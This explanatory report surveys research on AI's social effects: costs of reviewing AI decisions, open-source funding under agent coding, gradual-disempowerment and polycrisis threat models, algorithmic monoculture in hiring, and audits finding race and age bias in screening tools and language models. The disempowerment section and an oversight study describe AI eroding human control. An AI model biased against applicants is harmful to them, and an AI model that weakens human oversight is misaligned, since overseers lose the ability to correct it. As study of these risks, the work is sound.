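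A company in this position may sensibly delay using the AI or do without reviewers. It may even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Review takes less work when the AI's weaknesses are predictable, because people know where to look for mistakes.

Paying for accuracy is also a poor way to reward a reviewer. If the company paid $625 for each error she caught, it would pay about once every eight days and a careful check would cost it $1 on average, but she might be tempted to report borderline decisions as errors. Another option is to plant errors for her to find. Airports do this by sometimes adding a fake weapon to the X-ray images that baggage screeners check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses aimed at cases where human judgement should help most. The bonuses led people to make better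 decisions with AI, but the work took more mental effort and they completed fewer tasks.

Even with perfect incentives, catching one error costs $625 in careful checking when the error rate is 0.2 per cent. That is too much to spend on a claim for a cracked phone screen, but very little if the error is a wrongly refused cancer treatment. The insurer pays for the checking, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. This is another externality, and it gives companies a reason to review less than their customers would want.

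### Using shared resources without supporting them

Much modern software depends on open-source code, which anyone can use for free. The people who maintain it often benefit indirectly from its users. For example, a programmer reads the instructions on a project's website, notices that the maintainer sells support, and persuades her employer to buy some. Other users report bugs or offer the maintainer a job.

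Agents can cut this connection because they choose and install the code themselves. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it. One of its examples is Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages. Downloads have kept rising, but Tailwind's creator reports that visits to its online instructions have fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023, and revenue by close to 80 per cent. Lost visitors may not explain all of the lost revenue, since Tailwind sells ready-made designs, which AI can now produce too.

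There is better evidence from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Koren and colleagues cite research by del Rio-Chanona and others, who found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. This was an effect of a chatbot, before agents were common. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot saves time, but the answer stays in a private chat, where the next person with the same problem can't find it.

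In the economic model that Koren and colleagues built, vibe coding makes each piece of open-source software more useful but gives developers less reason to share new ones. The average benefit to users is

U = q × u × m^(1/σ)

where q is the average quality of the packages, u is how useful the technology makes each one, and m is the number available. The last term, σ, measures how easily one package can replace another. Suppose AI makes every package 20 per cent more useful, but the number of packages halves and their average quality stays the same. If σ is 2, users end up about 15 per cent worse off. If σ is 5, they are about 4 per cent better off, because a close substitute is usually available.

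Koren and colleagues conclude that users lose overall if maintainers can earn money only from people who deal with them directly. If only professional developers use vibe coding, and ordinary users still deal directly with maintainers, the result reverses and more good software appears. The main issue is therefore how maintainers get paid. Companies that sell services to large businesses depend less on website visitors, and AI companies could pay for the code their agents use. Agents could also report bugs and suggest fixes, though these reports don't bring maintainers paying customers.

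In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Harris (2026) likewise writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the main purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding. He co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June.

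A mathematician who spends five years on a problem and fails may still invent a useful method and train three students. An AI that proves the theorem in a week doesn't produce those by-products. People can study the proof afterwards, and might learn more from it than from five years of failure. But somebody has to fund that work, and grants may be harder to get for understanding a solved problem than for solving an open one.

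### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend these concerns to society as a whole. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence simply because they are needed. For example, a government that let its workers starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army.

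If AI does most of the work, people have less economic and political influence. A strike achieves little if agents can quickly replace the strikers, and people without wages have less money to spend on the companies they prefer. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. These losses can reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that help them replace more people. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, even if every agent does exactly what its user asked.

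Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps even rich, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities. They think this could end in human extinction and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it. They also suggest that people and firms will stop investing in human skills before AI can replace those skills, because they expect that it will. The fall in computing enrolment may be an early example.

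History gives some support to the premise that people have political influence because their work is needed. In 1893, Belgian workers won the vote for all adult men after a general strike, which would have been far less effective if machines could have run the mines. Oil-rich countries are another rough test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing people's work. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and it put much of its oil revenue into a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although Norway still needs its people to work.

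The most obvious reply is that voting and ownership don't depend on labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not they work. If voters taxed AI companies or gave everyone a stake in them, people could keep an income and some control after their work had lost its value.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people well off. But these protections may be weaker than they look. Pensioners don't work, but they live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to draw one themselves, so their position is little evidence of how people would fare in a country where hardly anyone works. Election results matter only if officials carry them out. A president who wants to ignore a result now needs thousands of clerks, police officers and soldiers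 to cooperate, and some will refuse. If agents did those jobs and followed every order, that safeguard would disappear. A family that owns a small stake in AI companies through $5,000 in a pension fund gets a little income from them but has no real say in what they do.

Another weakness is the assumption that AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. AI progress could stall if laid-off workers stopped buying things or angry voters blocked new data centres. People would then have a chance to respond, though perhaps only after a lot of damage.

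*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes the more modest case that harms such as unemployment, disinformation and concentrated power could make one another worse and eventually lead to catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI might help. The evidence so far supports that level of concern better than a forecast of human extinction, since people still do most of the work and no country has yet tested what happens when people no longer do most of it.

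The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. While employers and governments still need people, people can vote to secure a share of AI's profits and to keep humans in the jobs that make elections matter. Those protections would be much harder to win once people were no longer needed.

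## How shared models turn many separate decisions into one

Someone who doesn't get one job can usually apply for another, which helps because employers differ. But when employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is called algorithmic monoculture, an applicant may send a dozen applications and in effect receive one decision. A bias can then do much more damage, even though no single decision has become more biased.

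### Four applications, one decision

Suppose four employers each reject 40 per cent of applicants, and everyone applies to all four. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject the same person is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. If all four rely on one shared decision, the chance is 40 per cent. If one applicant in five gets a shared decision and the rest get independent ones, the overall chance is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.6, or about 10 per cent.

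| | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all four | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 40% | 2.6% | 1 |
| Shared decision for one applicant in five | 40% | 10% | 3.9 times |
| One shared decision | 40% | 40% | 15.6 times |

A person faces systemic rejection when every employer they apply to rejects them. The last column follows *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce.

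An auditor who looked at one employer would find the same 40 per cent rejection rate in every row. Comparing groups at that employer wouldn't show whether decisions were shared either. If each employer rejects 50 per cent of older applicants and 30 per cent of younger ones, and the four decide independently, about 6 per cent of older applicants and 1 per cent of younger ones are rejected by all four. With one shared decision, those figures are 50 and 30 per cent. The gap grows from about 5 percentage points to 20, although the older group's risk relative to the younger group's falls.

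Independence is a demanding baseline, because some people should be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. If half the applicants in the example had a 60 per cent chance of rejection at each employer and the other half had a 20 per cent chance, careful independent recruiters would still reject 6.6 per cent of people everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that independence nevertheless closely predicted the systemic rejections in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. Where employers used hiring algorithms, the paper found higher rates than independence predicts.

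### Why firms may all buy a tool that makes them worse off

Shared algorithms can also harm the employers who use them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives every user the same ranking. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, both firms may choose the algorithm even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

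In an invented example, a large pool contains one outstanding applicant. Each recruiter has a 50 per cent chance of ranking her first, independently of the other recruiter and the algorithm. The algorithm has a 62 per cent chance of ranking her first and a 10 per cent chance of ranking her second. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

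| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 36% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms use it. Each then has a 36 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 37.5 per cent if both used recruiters. The chance falls because, if the algorithm has underrated her, the firm that chooses second works from the same mistaken list, whereas a second recruiter would assess her afresh. She is worse off too, because the chance that neither firm hires her rises from 25 to 28 per cent.

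The loss in this example is small, as it is in some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off, and under some assumptions about the errors in rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

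*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that, however many firms and sources of advice there are, the firms' own choices can't reduce the total quality of hires below half of the best achievable level. The paper calls this "rather reassuring", but the bound rules out only the very worst outcomes, since it still allows a loss of up to half.

### When a repeated quirk becomes a wrong

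Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, though most people would probably call it unfair to lose a job for a silly reason. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of her race, or breaking a promise about how applicants will be chosen, is wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness.

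Machine learning produces quirks of this kind when a model picks up accidental patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting. In Creel and Hellman's example, the few Williams College graduates in a dataset all happened to be terrible employees, so the software gives a lower score to everyone who went there. A Williams graduate loses one opportunity if a single firm uses the software, but she may be unable to work in her field at all if most firms in it do.

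Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, even when the algorithm is accurate. Unlike an arbitrary rule, an accurate algorithm at least helps employers find good staff. Standard fairness tests could miss the problem, because software can reject equal shares of each race and sex while misjudging the same individuals everywhere.

### Why another vendor may not help

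Creel and Hellman support stopping any one vendor from dominating a field, but they warn that competing vendors may still train on the same data. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. Systems that different teams trained on it share some strange errors, such as mistaking a dragonfly on a cross-hatched lawn chair for a manhole cover.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components lead to shared failures. On three fairness datasets, training different systems on shared data reliably made them fail the same people. Results were mixed when systems were built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a simple final layer on top of the model led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. A company that only writes instructions for a rented agent changes the underlying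 model even less, but the study did not test this case.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
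| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who fail the same exam question often pick the same wrong answer too. But models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. An employer who switches from one leading model to another may therefore gain less variety than they expect.

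Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, then simulated employers who interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews if the employers judged independently, compared with 75 per cent if they all used one ranking. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but still left far more applicants without an interview than independent judgements would. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable, since every employer was filling the same kind of job.

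The models in that experiment are now at least two years old. *Monocultural Biases*, a newer study by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), compared models from ten companies, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy in one of 76 graduate occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated each comparison 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant in most of the repeats. If the models had chosen at random each time, about 0.2 per cent of applicants would have been excluded.

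The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about things other than race, sex and age. These were probably skills and experience, which an employer would want the models to consider.

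But post-training also made the models less favourable to older applicants, by 3.6 percentage points on average, with eight of the ten models shifting that way. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 per cent of applicants whose graduation dates suggested an age of 45 or more, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who appeared to be 35 or younger. An employer who replaced one of these models because of its age bias would probably find some of the same bias in the new one.

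All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and they saw lists of job titles and skills rather than full CVs, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading commercial agents. But there is no sign that better models are free of the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their combined judgments were equivalent to only about two independent opinions. If the four employers in the first example had only two independent opinions, 16 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all four.

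### Who gains when employers agree

The main defence of shared algorithms is that people can be worse. Recruiters often share prejudices, so their decisions aren't fully independent either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A bias in one shared algorithm may also be easier to find and fix than the same bias spread across hundreds of recruiters.

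Replacing prejudiced recruiters with a fair shared algorithm can give a group more interviews on average but leave more of its members with none. Suppose four recruiters each reject 60 per cent of applicants with foreign accents, and an algorithm used by all four would reject 40 per cent. With the algorithm, these applicants get 2.4 interviews on average instead of 1.6. But 40 per cent of them get no interviews, compared with only 13 per cent if the recruiters decide independently. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to get no interviews than to get only one or two.

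Hedden and Raghavan's most important objection is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one, whichever algorithms employers use. If four employers all want the same 60 people, they can't all hire them, so some will have to turn to people they rejected. The 40 per cent in the first example is therefore the share of applicants rejected at screening, not a forecast of unemployment.

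This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work, but a weaker one to the Williams graduate, who is still considered last for no good reason. It also depends on employers going back to their lists, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some searches may fail when firms pursue the same candidates. And some opportunities aren't limited in number. Banks can open as many accounts as they like, so if they all used the same fraud detector, none would have to reconsider a customer the detector had wrongly flagged.

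Some applicants gain when firms share an algorithm. In the model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), an applicant who scores well on the shared algorithm gets offers from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. When firms judge separately, a successful applicant may have only one offer, from a firm she ranks near the bottom. A shared algorithm makes some strong applicants more likely to get their favourite job but also more likely to get none.

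A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, since each extra one no longer gets an independent judgment. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, when employers chose at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When employers shared a model, they were only about twice as likely. This is fairer to people who can't afford to apply widely. Peng and Garg note, for example, that students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

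However, Peng and Garg say their results don't address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias. Hedden and Raghavan do consider whole groups, and conclude that how well a mixture of algorithms would protect them depends on the algorithms available. A mixture would offer some protection if each algorithm were extremely biased against some group, but not always the same one, and much less if they all shared a bias. The evidence on age from Bone and colleagues is closer to the case of a shared bias.

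Competition might correct some of this, because a firm that looks where its rivals don't can hire good people they overlooked. But an agent may not do this by itself. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rewards favoured being different, whereas people diverged. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the agents began in extreme agreement, but whether this lasted depended on how the market worked, including how prices and ratings responded.

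### Randomness and variety as remedies

As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to the algorithms so that decisions are less uniform. For example, if the four employers share an algorithm that rejects 40 per cent of applicants, each employer could pick some of the rejected people by lottery and interview them too.

| Share of rejected applicants each employer interviews | Rejected by all four | Extra interviews per 100 applicants, at each employer |
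|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 26% | 4 |
| 25% | 13% | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 20 |

A small lottery therefore helps a fair number of people, but matching the level reached by independent decisions takes a third more interviews. Each employer also needs a separate draw. If the vendor drew one set of names and sent it to every employer, the same people would get four interviews and everyone else would still get none.

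Employers could save money by limiting the lottery to applicants who narrowly missed the cut, where the algorithm's score is least informative. That would not help applicants the algorithm wrongly ranked at the bottom. Each employer also pays for its own interviews, while much of the benefit goes to applicants it never hires, so few employers are likely to hold a lottery unless a law or a large customer requires it.

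Hedden and Raghavan doubt that lotteries are fairer. If one candidate is better than another, fairness may require giving her the job. Even if it requires chances in proportion to merit, a lottery can give the weaker candidate too high a chance. If the fair chances are 90 and 10 per cent, for example, always choosing the better candidate is closer to that than tossing a coin. This is a strong argument against large lotteries when the algorithm is good at judging merit, but a much weaker one when the algorithm's mistakes are the reason for having a lottery.

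The other remedy is to build models that differ. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. If the mistake came from random choices made during training, retraining with new ones may fix it, and under certain conditions the chance that every model fails the person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

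If the mistake comes from the data, retraining a model won't help much. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 learned the job in the army, and the training data cover 1,000 qualified people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data include nobody with that background, and if so, every model trained on them may reject such people. With 5,000 qualified people, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Collecting that much more data is expensive, and an employer who rents an agent usually has no say in what its developer collects.

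Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers hired the best candidates when they all used the latest models, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did. An employer who chose an older model for variety would probably hire slightly weaker candidates, while much of the benefit would again go to applicants at other firms.

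Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one that averages their scores. In their simulations, employers hired better people with this combined algorithm than with separate algorithms, and did worst with a single ordinary algorithm. But every employer would then use the same average, so the ranking would improve without anyone getting a second opinion.

Bone and colleagues recommend that developers build their own post-training data instead of using common public sets, and that regulators use standard tests to compare bias across firms' systems. Kim and colleagues note that existing audit laws, such as New York City's, focus on individual hiring tools, and that few studies examine how the errors of different tools overlap. A regulator could start by sending the same few thousand test applications to every major vendor and counting the applications that every vendor's tool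 rejects.

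## What automated hiring has done to applicants

The best evidence of how hiring software used by many employers affects real applicants comes from pymetrics, an American company that screened people with computer games. Its records show racial gaps that were not visible in its published averages. They also show that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if each employer had decided independently. But the records end in 2022, before hiring tools built on language models became common. Tests of language models have produced conflicting results about which groups they favour, and in one large field experiment an AI interviewer helped more people get jobs.

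### Screening people with games

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and three colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers were in finance, manufacturing, technology and other industries. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people who already did the job from that of people chosen at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58 per cent of the applicants for a position.

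Employers made the final choice, and the researchers don't know how they used pymetrics's recommendations. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many to review by hand. This is a fair assumption, though some people who weren't recommended may still have got an interview.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators look for adverse impact by comparing how often different groups pass a stage of hiring. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group rate to get an impact ratio. A group faces adverse impact if its ratio is below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") and the gap is statistically significant.

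To test significance, let s₁ be the highest group's selection rate and s₂ the other group's, with n₁ and n₂ applicants. If p is the selection rate for both groups combined, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The gap in selection rates is significant if z is at least 1.96. If an employer selects 60 per cent of 1,000 white applicants and 45 per cent of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.9, which counts as adverse impact. With only 40 Black applicants, the ratio would be the same but z would be 1.89, and the employer would pass. The rule can therefore miss a biased tool if few members of a group apply.

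Failing the test can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't make an employer's conduct illegal. The employer can then argue that its selection method finds people who do the job well. Investigators may ask whether a less discriminatory method would have worked equally well, which can't be determined from the pymetrics data.

### What the averages hid

Pymetrics had already published selection rates for all its applications together, and they raised no concern. Bommasani and colleagues also found no ratio below the threshold when they pooled the data. Pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Even when the researchers compared each group with the most successful group at each position and averaged the results, the ratio for Black applicants stayed above the threshold, at 0.84.

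But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidance is to assess adverse impact separately for each job. The researchers therefore tested each position for which enough applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended overall | Average impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.84 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
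| Asian | 53.3% | 0.87 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.92 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.96 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

A tenth of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black people's applications. One likely reason is that a gap is easier to detect at a position with many applicants. If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended as often as the most successful group at the positions with adverse impact against them, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone through.

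These counts include a standard correction that limits the share of false positives, because some positions will fail by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. Without the correction, the figures would be 17.6 per cent of positions for Black applicants and 8.5 per cent for Asian applicants.

Gaps between men and women were much rarer. Only 17 positions had adverse impact against women, and one had it against men. The results were more worrying when race and sex were combined, as 51 per cent of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. This may be partly because the combined groups are smaller, so their selection rates vary more by chance and the rate used for comparison can be higher.

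Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how averages can hide bias, using the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. The numbers here are invented, with 100 applicants from each group for each job.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
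|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 | 100 | 0.91 |

If a hiring tool favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs but disadvantages them for accounting jobs, the two gaps can offset each other in an average, even though the warehouse results don't help Black accountants. In the pymetrics data, though, few positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so the average probably hid the worst positions mainly by mixing them with many that had smaller gaps.

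About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect this to make their counts too low, because they had to leave out positions with too few known members of a group. The impact ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race played the games differently from those who didn't.

### How bias got into the games

Pymetrics's models scored people on how they played games, and were not given their names or CVs. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Bana guesses that some gameplay acts as a proxy for race. One game, in which players pop balloons, is meant to measure tolerance for risk. Someone who has struggled to afford food may play it more cautiously than someone who never has, and poverty rates differ between racial groups.

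The training data could also contribute. If a bank's current analysts are mostly white, a model trained to find people who play like them may favour white applicants. Bana notes that the data don't show who those employees were, so the study can't test this explanation.

Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study pymetrics paid for, outside researchers examined seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. This wasn't enough, possibly because a job's applicants differed from the people whose data pymetrics had used to check the model. Bana told Smith she was surprised by the amount of bias because she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

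None of this proves that the games were worse than human recruiters. Stanford HAI says in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not compare them with another way of filling the same jobs, and Bana acknowledges that it contains no causal evidence. Human recruiters also discriminate. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7 per cent of positions.

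That 7 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 10.6 per cent at pymetrics. Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants equally qualified, so they measured how employers responded to a name. The pymetrics figure compares real groups of applicants, who may differ in other ways.

### Rejected by every position

Most applicants in the pymetrics data (84 per cent) applied only once. Among those who applied four times, 10 per cent received no recommendation from pymetrics for any position, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied ten times.

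Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with the rates expected if each position kept its own rejection rate but decisions were independent. The observed rates were higher regardless of the number of applications.

The next table compares these results with Kline and colleagues' experiment. The expected figures for pymetrics are rough because they are calculated as if every position rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8 per cent.

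| | Rejected everywhere, expected if independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics, 4 applications | about 3% | 10% |
| Pymetrics, 10 applications | about 0.02% | 4% |
| Fictitious applicants, 4 applications | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| Fictitious applicants, 10 applications | 6.4% | 3.2% |

The fictitious applicants failed more often because employers contacted only about a quarter of them. But across all numbers of applications, their results were close to what independent decisions would produce, and the small differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). The researchers suggest that the extra agreement at pymetrics may come from one vendor assessing everyone.

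This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few real differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants vary much more, and the pymetrics researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they can't tell how much of the agreement was justified. The result for ten applications also rests on only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers almost 36,000 people.

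However, pymetrics could repeat a mistake because it stored each person's gameplay and reused it for any application in the next 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache or an unreliable internet connection, several employers could judge them on that result over almost a year. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that used the same one.

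### Would applying more widely help?

Because the models always give the same score for the same gameplay, Bommasani and colleagues could examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and got results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models.

Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers ran a second simulation in which people applied only to positions that shared applicants with those they had actually chosen. The average person still had 145 models to choose from, compared with 1.23 in reality.

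In this simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent. With independent decisions, they would have needed ten. A recommendation only meant that a person might look at the application, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

Employers could find out whether their software rejects good applicants by letting a random sample skip the first stage and seeing how they do, as Bana recommends. This would provide the measure of quality that the study lacked and let employers observe people they would normally screen out.

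### When language models read CVs

Hiring tools built on language models usually read CVs, so researchers can test them by changing only the name on a CV. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using models that turn text into numbers to measure how closely a CV matches a job description. They report that the models favoured white-sounding names in 85 per cent of tests and female names in 11 per cent.

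Later audits of chat models often found bias in the other direction, at least on sex:

| Audit | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* | Five models scored about 361,000 CVs | Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men |
| Rozado (2025), *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* | 22 models chose between a man and a woman for 70 professions | Chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
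| Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* | Models chose whom to interview, given realistic company details | Where bias appeared, it favoured women and Black applicants |
| Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* | ChatGPT wrote and rated CVs | Made women younger and less experienced, and rated older men more highly |

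Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. A model that compares two people at once may detect that they differ by sex and adjust its choice to look fair, which a model that matches text can't do. Guilbeault and colleagues also used ChatGPT to write the CVs, so its assumptions about women's careers could affect the result. The other studies used the same CVs for both sexes.

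Small changes to the task can affect bias as much as the choice of model. Karvonen and Marks found little bias with simple prompts, but gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points when they added details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably close these gaps. Suppressing the models' internal signals for race and sex usually reduced them to below 1 percentage point, but an employer that rents a model usually can't change its internals.

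A 12-percentage-point gap in interview rates can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how selective the employer is. Interview rates of 62 and 50 per cent give a ratio of 0.81, which passes. Rates of 42 and 30 per cent give a ratio of 0.71, which fails if there are enough applicants. A preference that looks acceptable when an employer interviews most applicants can therefore become adverse impact when jobs are scarce.

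Rozado's models also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time, a stronger effect than that of sex. An employer could remove most of this order effect by running every comparison in both orders, though that would double the number of comparisons. Models may also favour CVs that AI helped to write.

Audits that only change applicants' names can't reveal every bias. The pymetrics models were never given names and still had adverse impact. A language model could score "Emily" and "Lakisha" the same but give lower scores for employment gaps that are more common in one group. Most of these audits also didn't test for age bias, which is central to the biggest lawsuit over AI hiring.

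These results come from laboratory tests, so they show what models might do if employers used them rather than what they have done to applicants. No published study has tracked real applicants as an agent screens, interviews and ranks them for many employers. Human review may not remove the bias. In an experiment reported in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), people largely followed a biased AI's advice.

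### An AI interviewer that helped applicants

The strongest evidence that automation can help applicants comes from a field experiment on job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire, based on the interviews and a standardised test.

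Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer: about 9.7 per cent got one, compared with 8.7 per cent of other applicants. They were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to be in it after 30 days. These two increases are almost the same, so the extra recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

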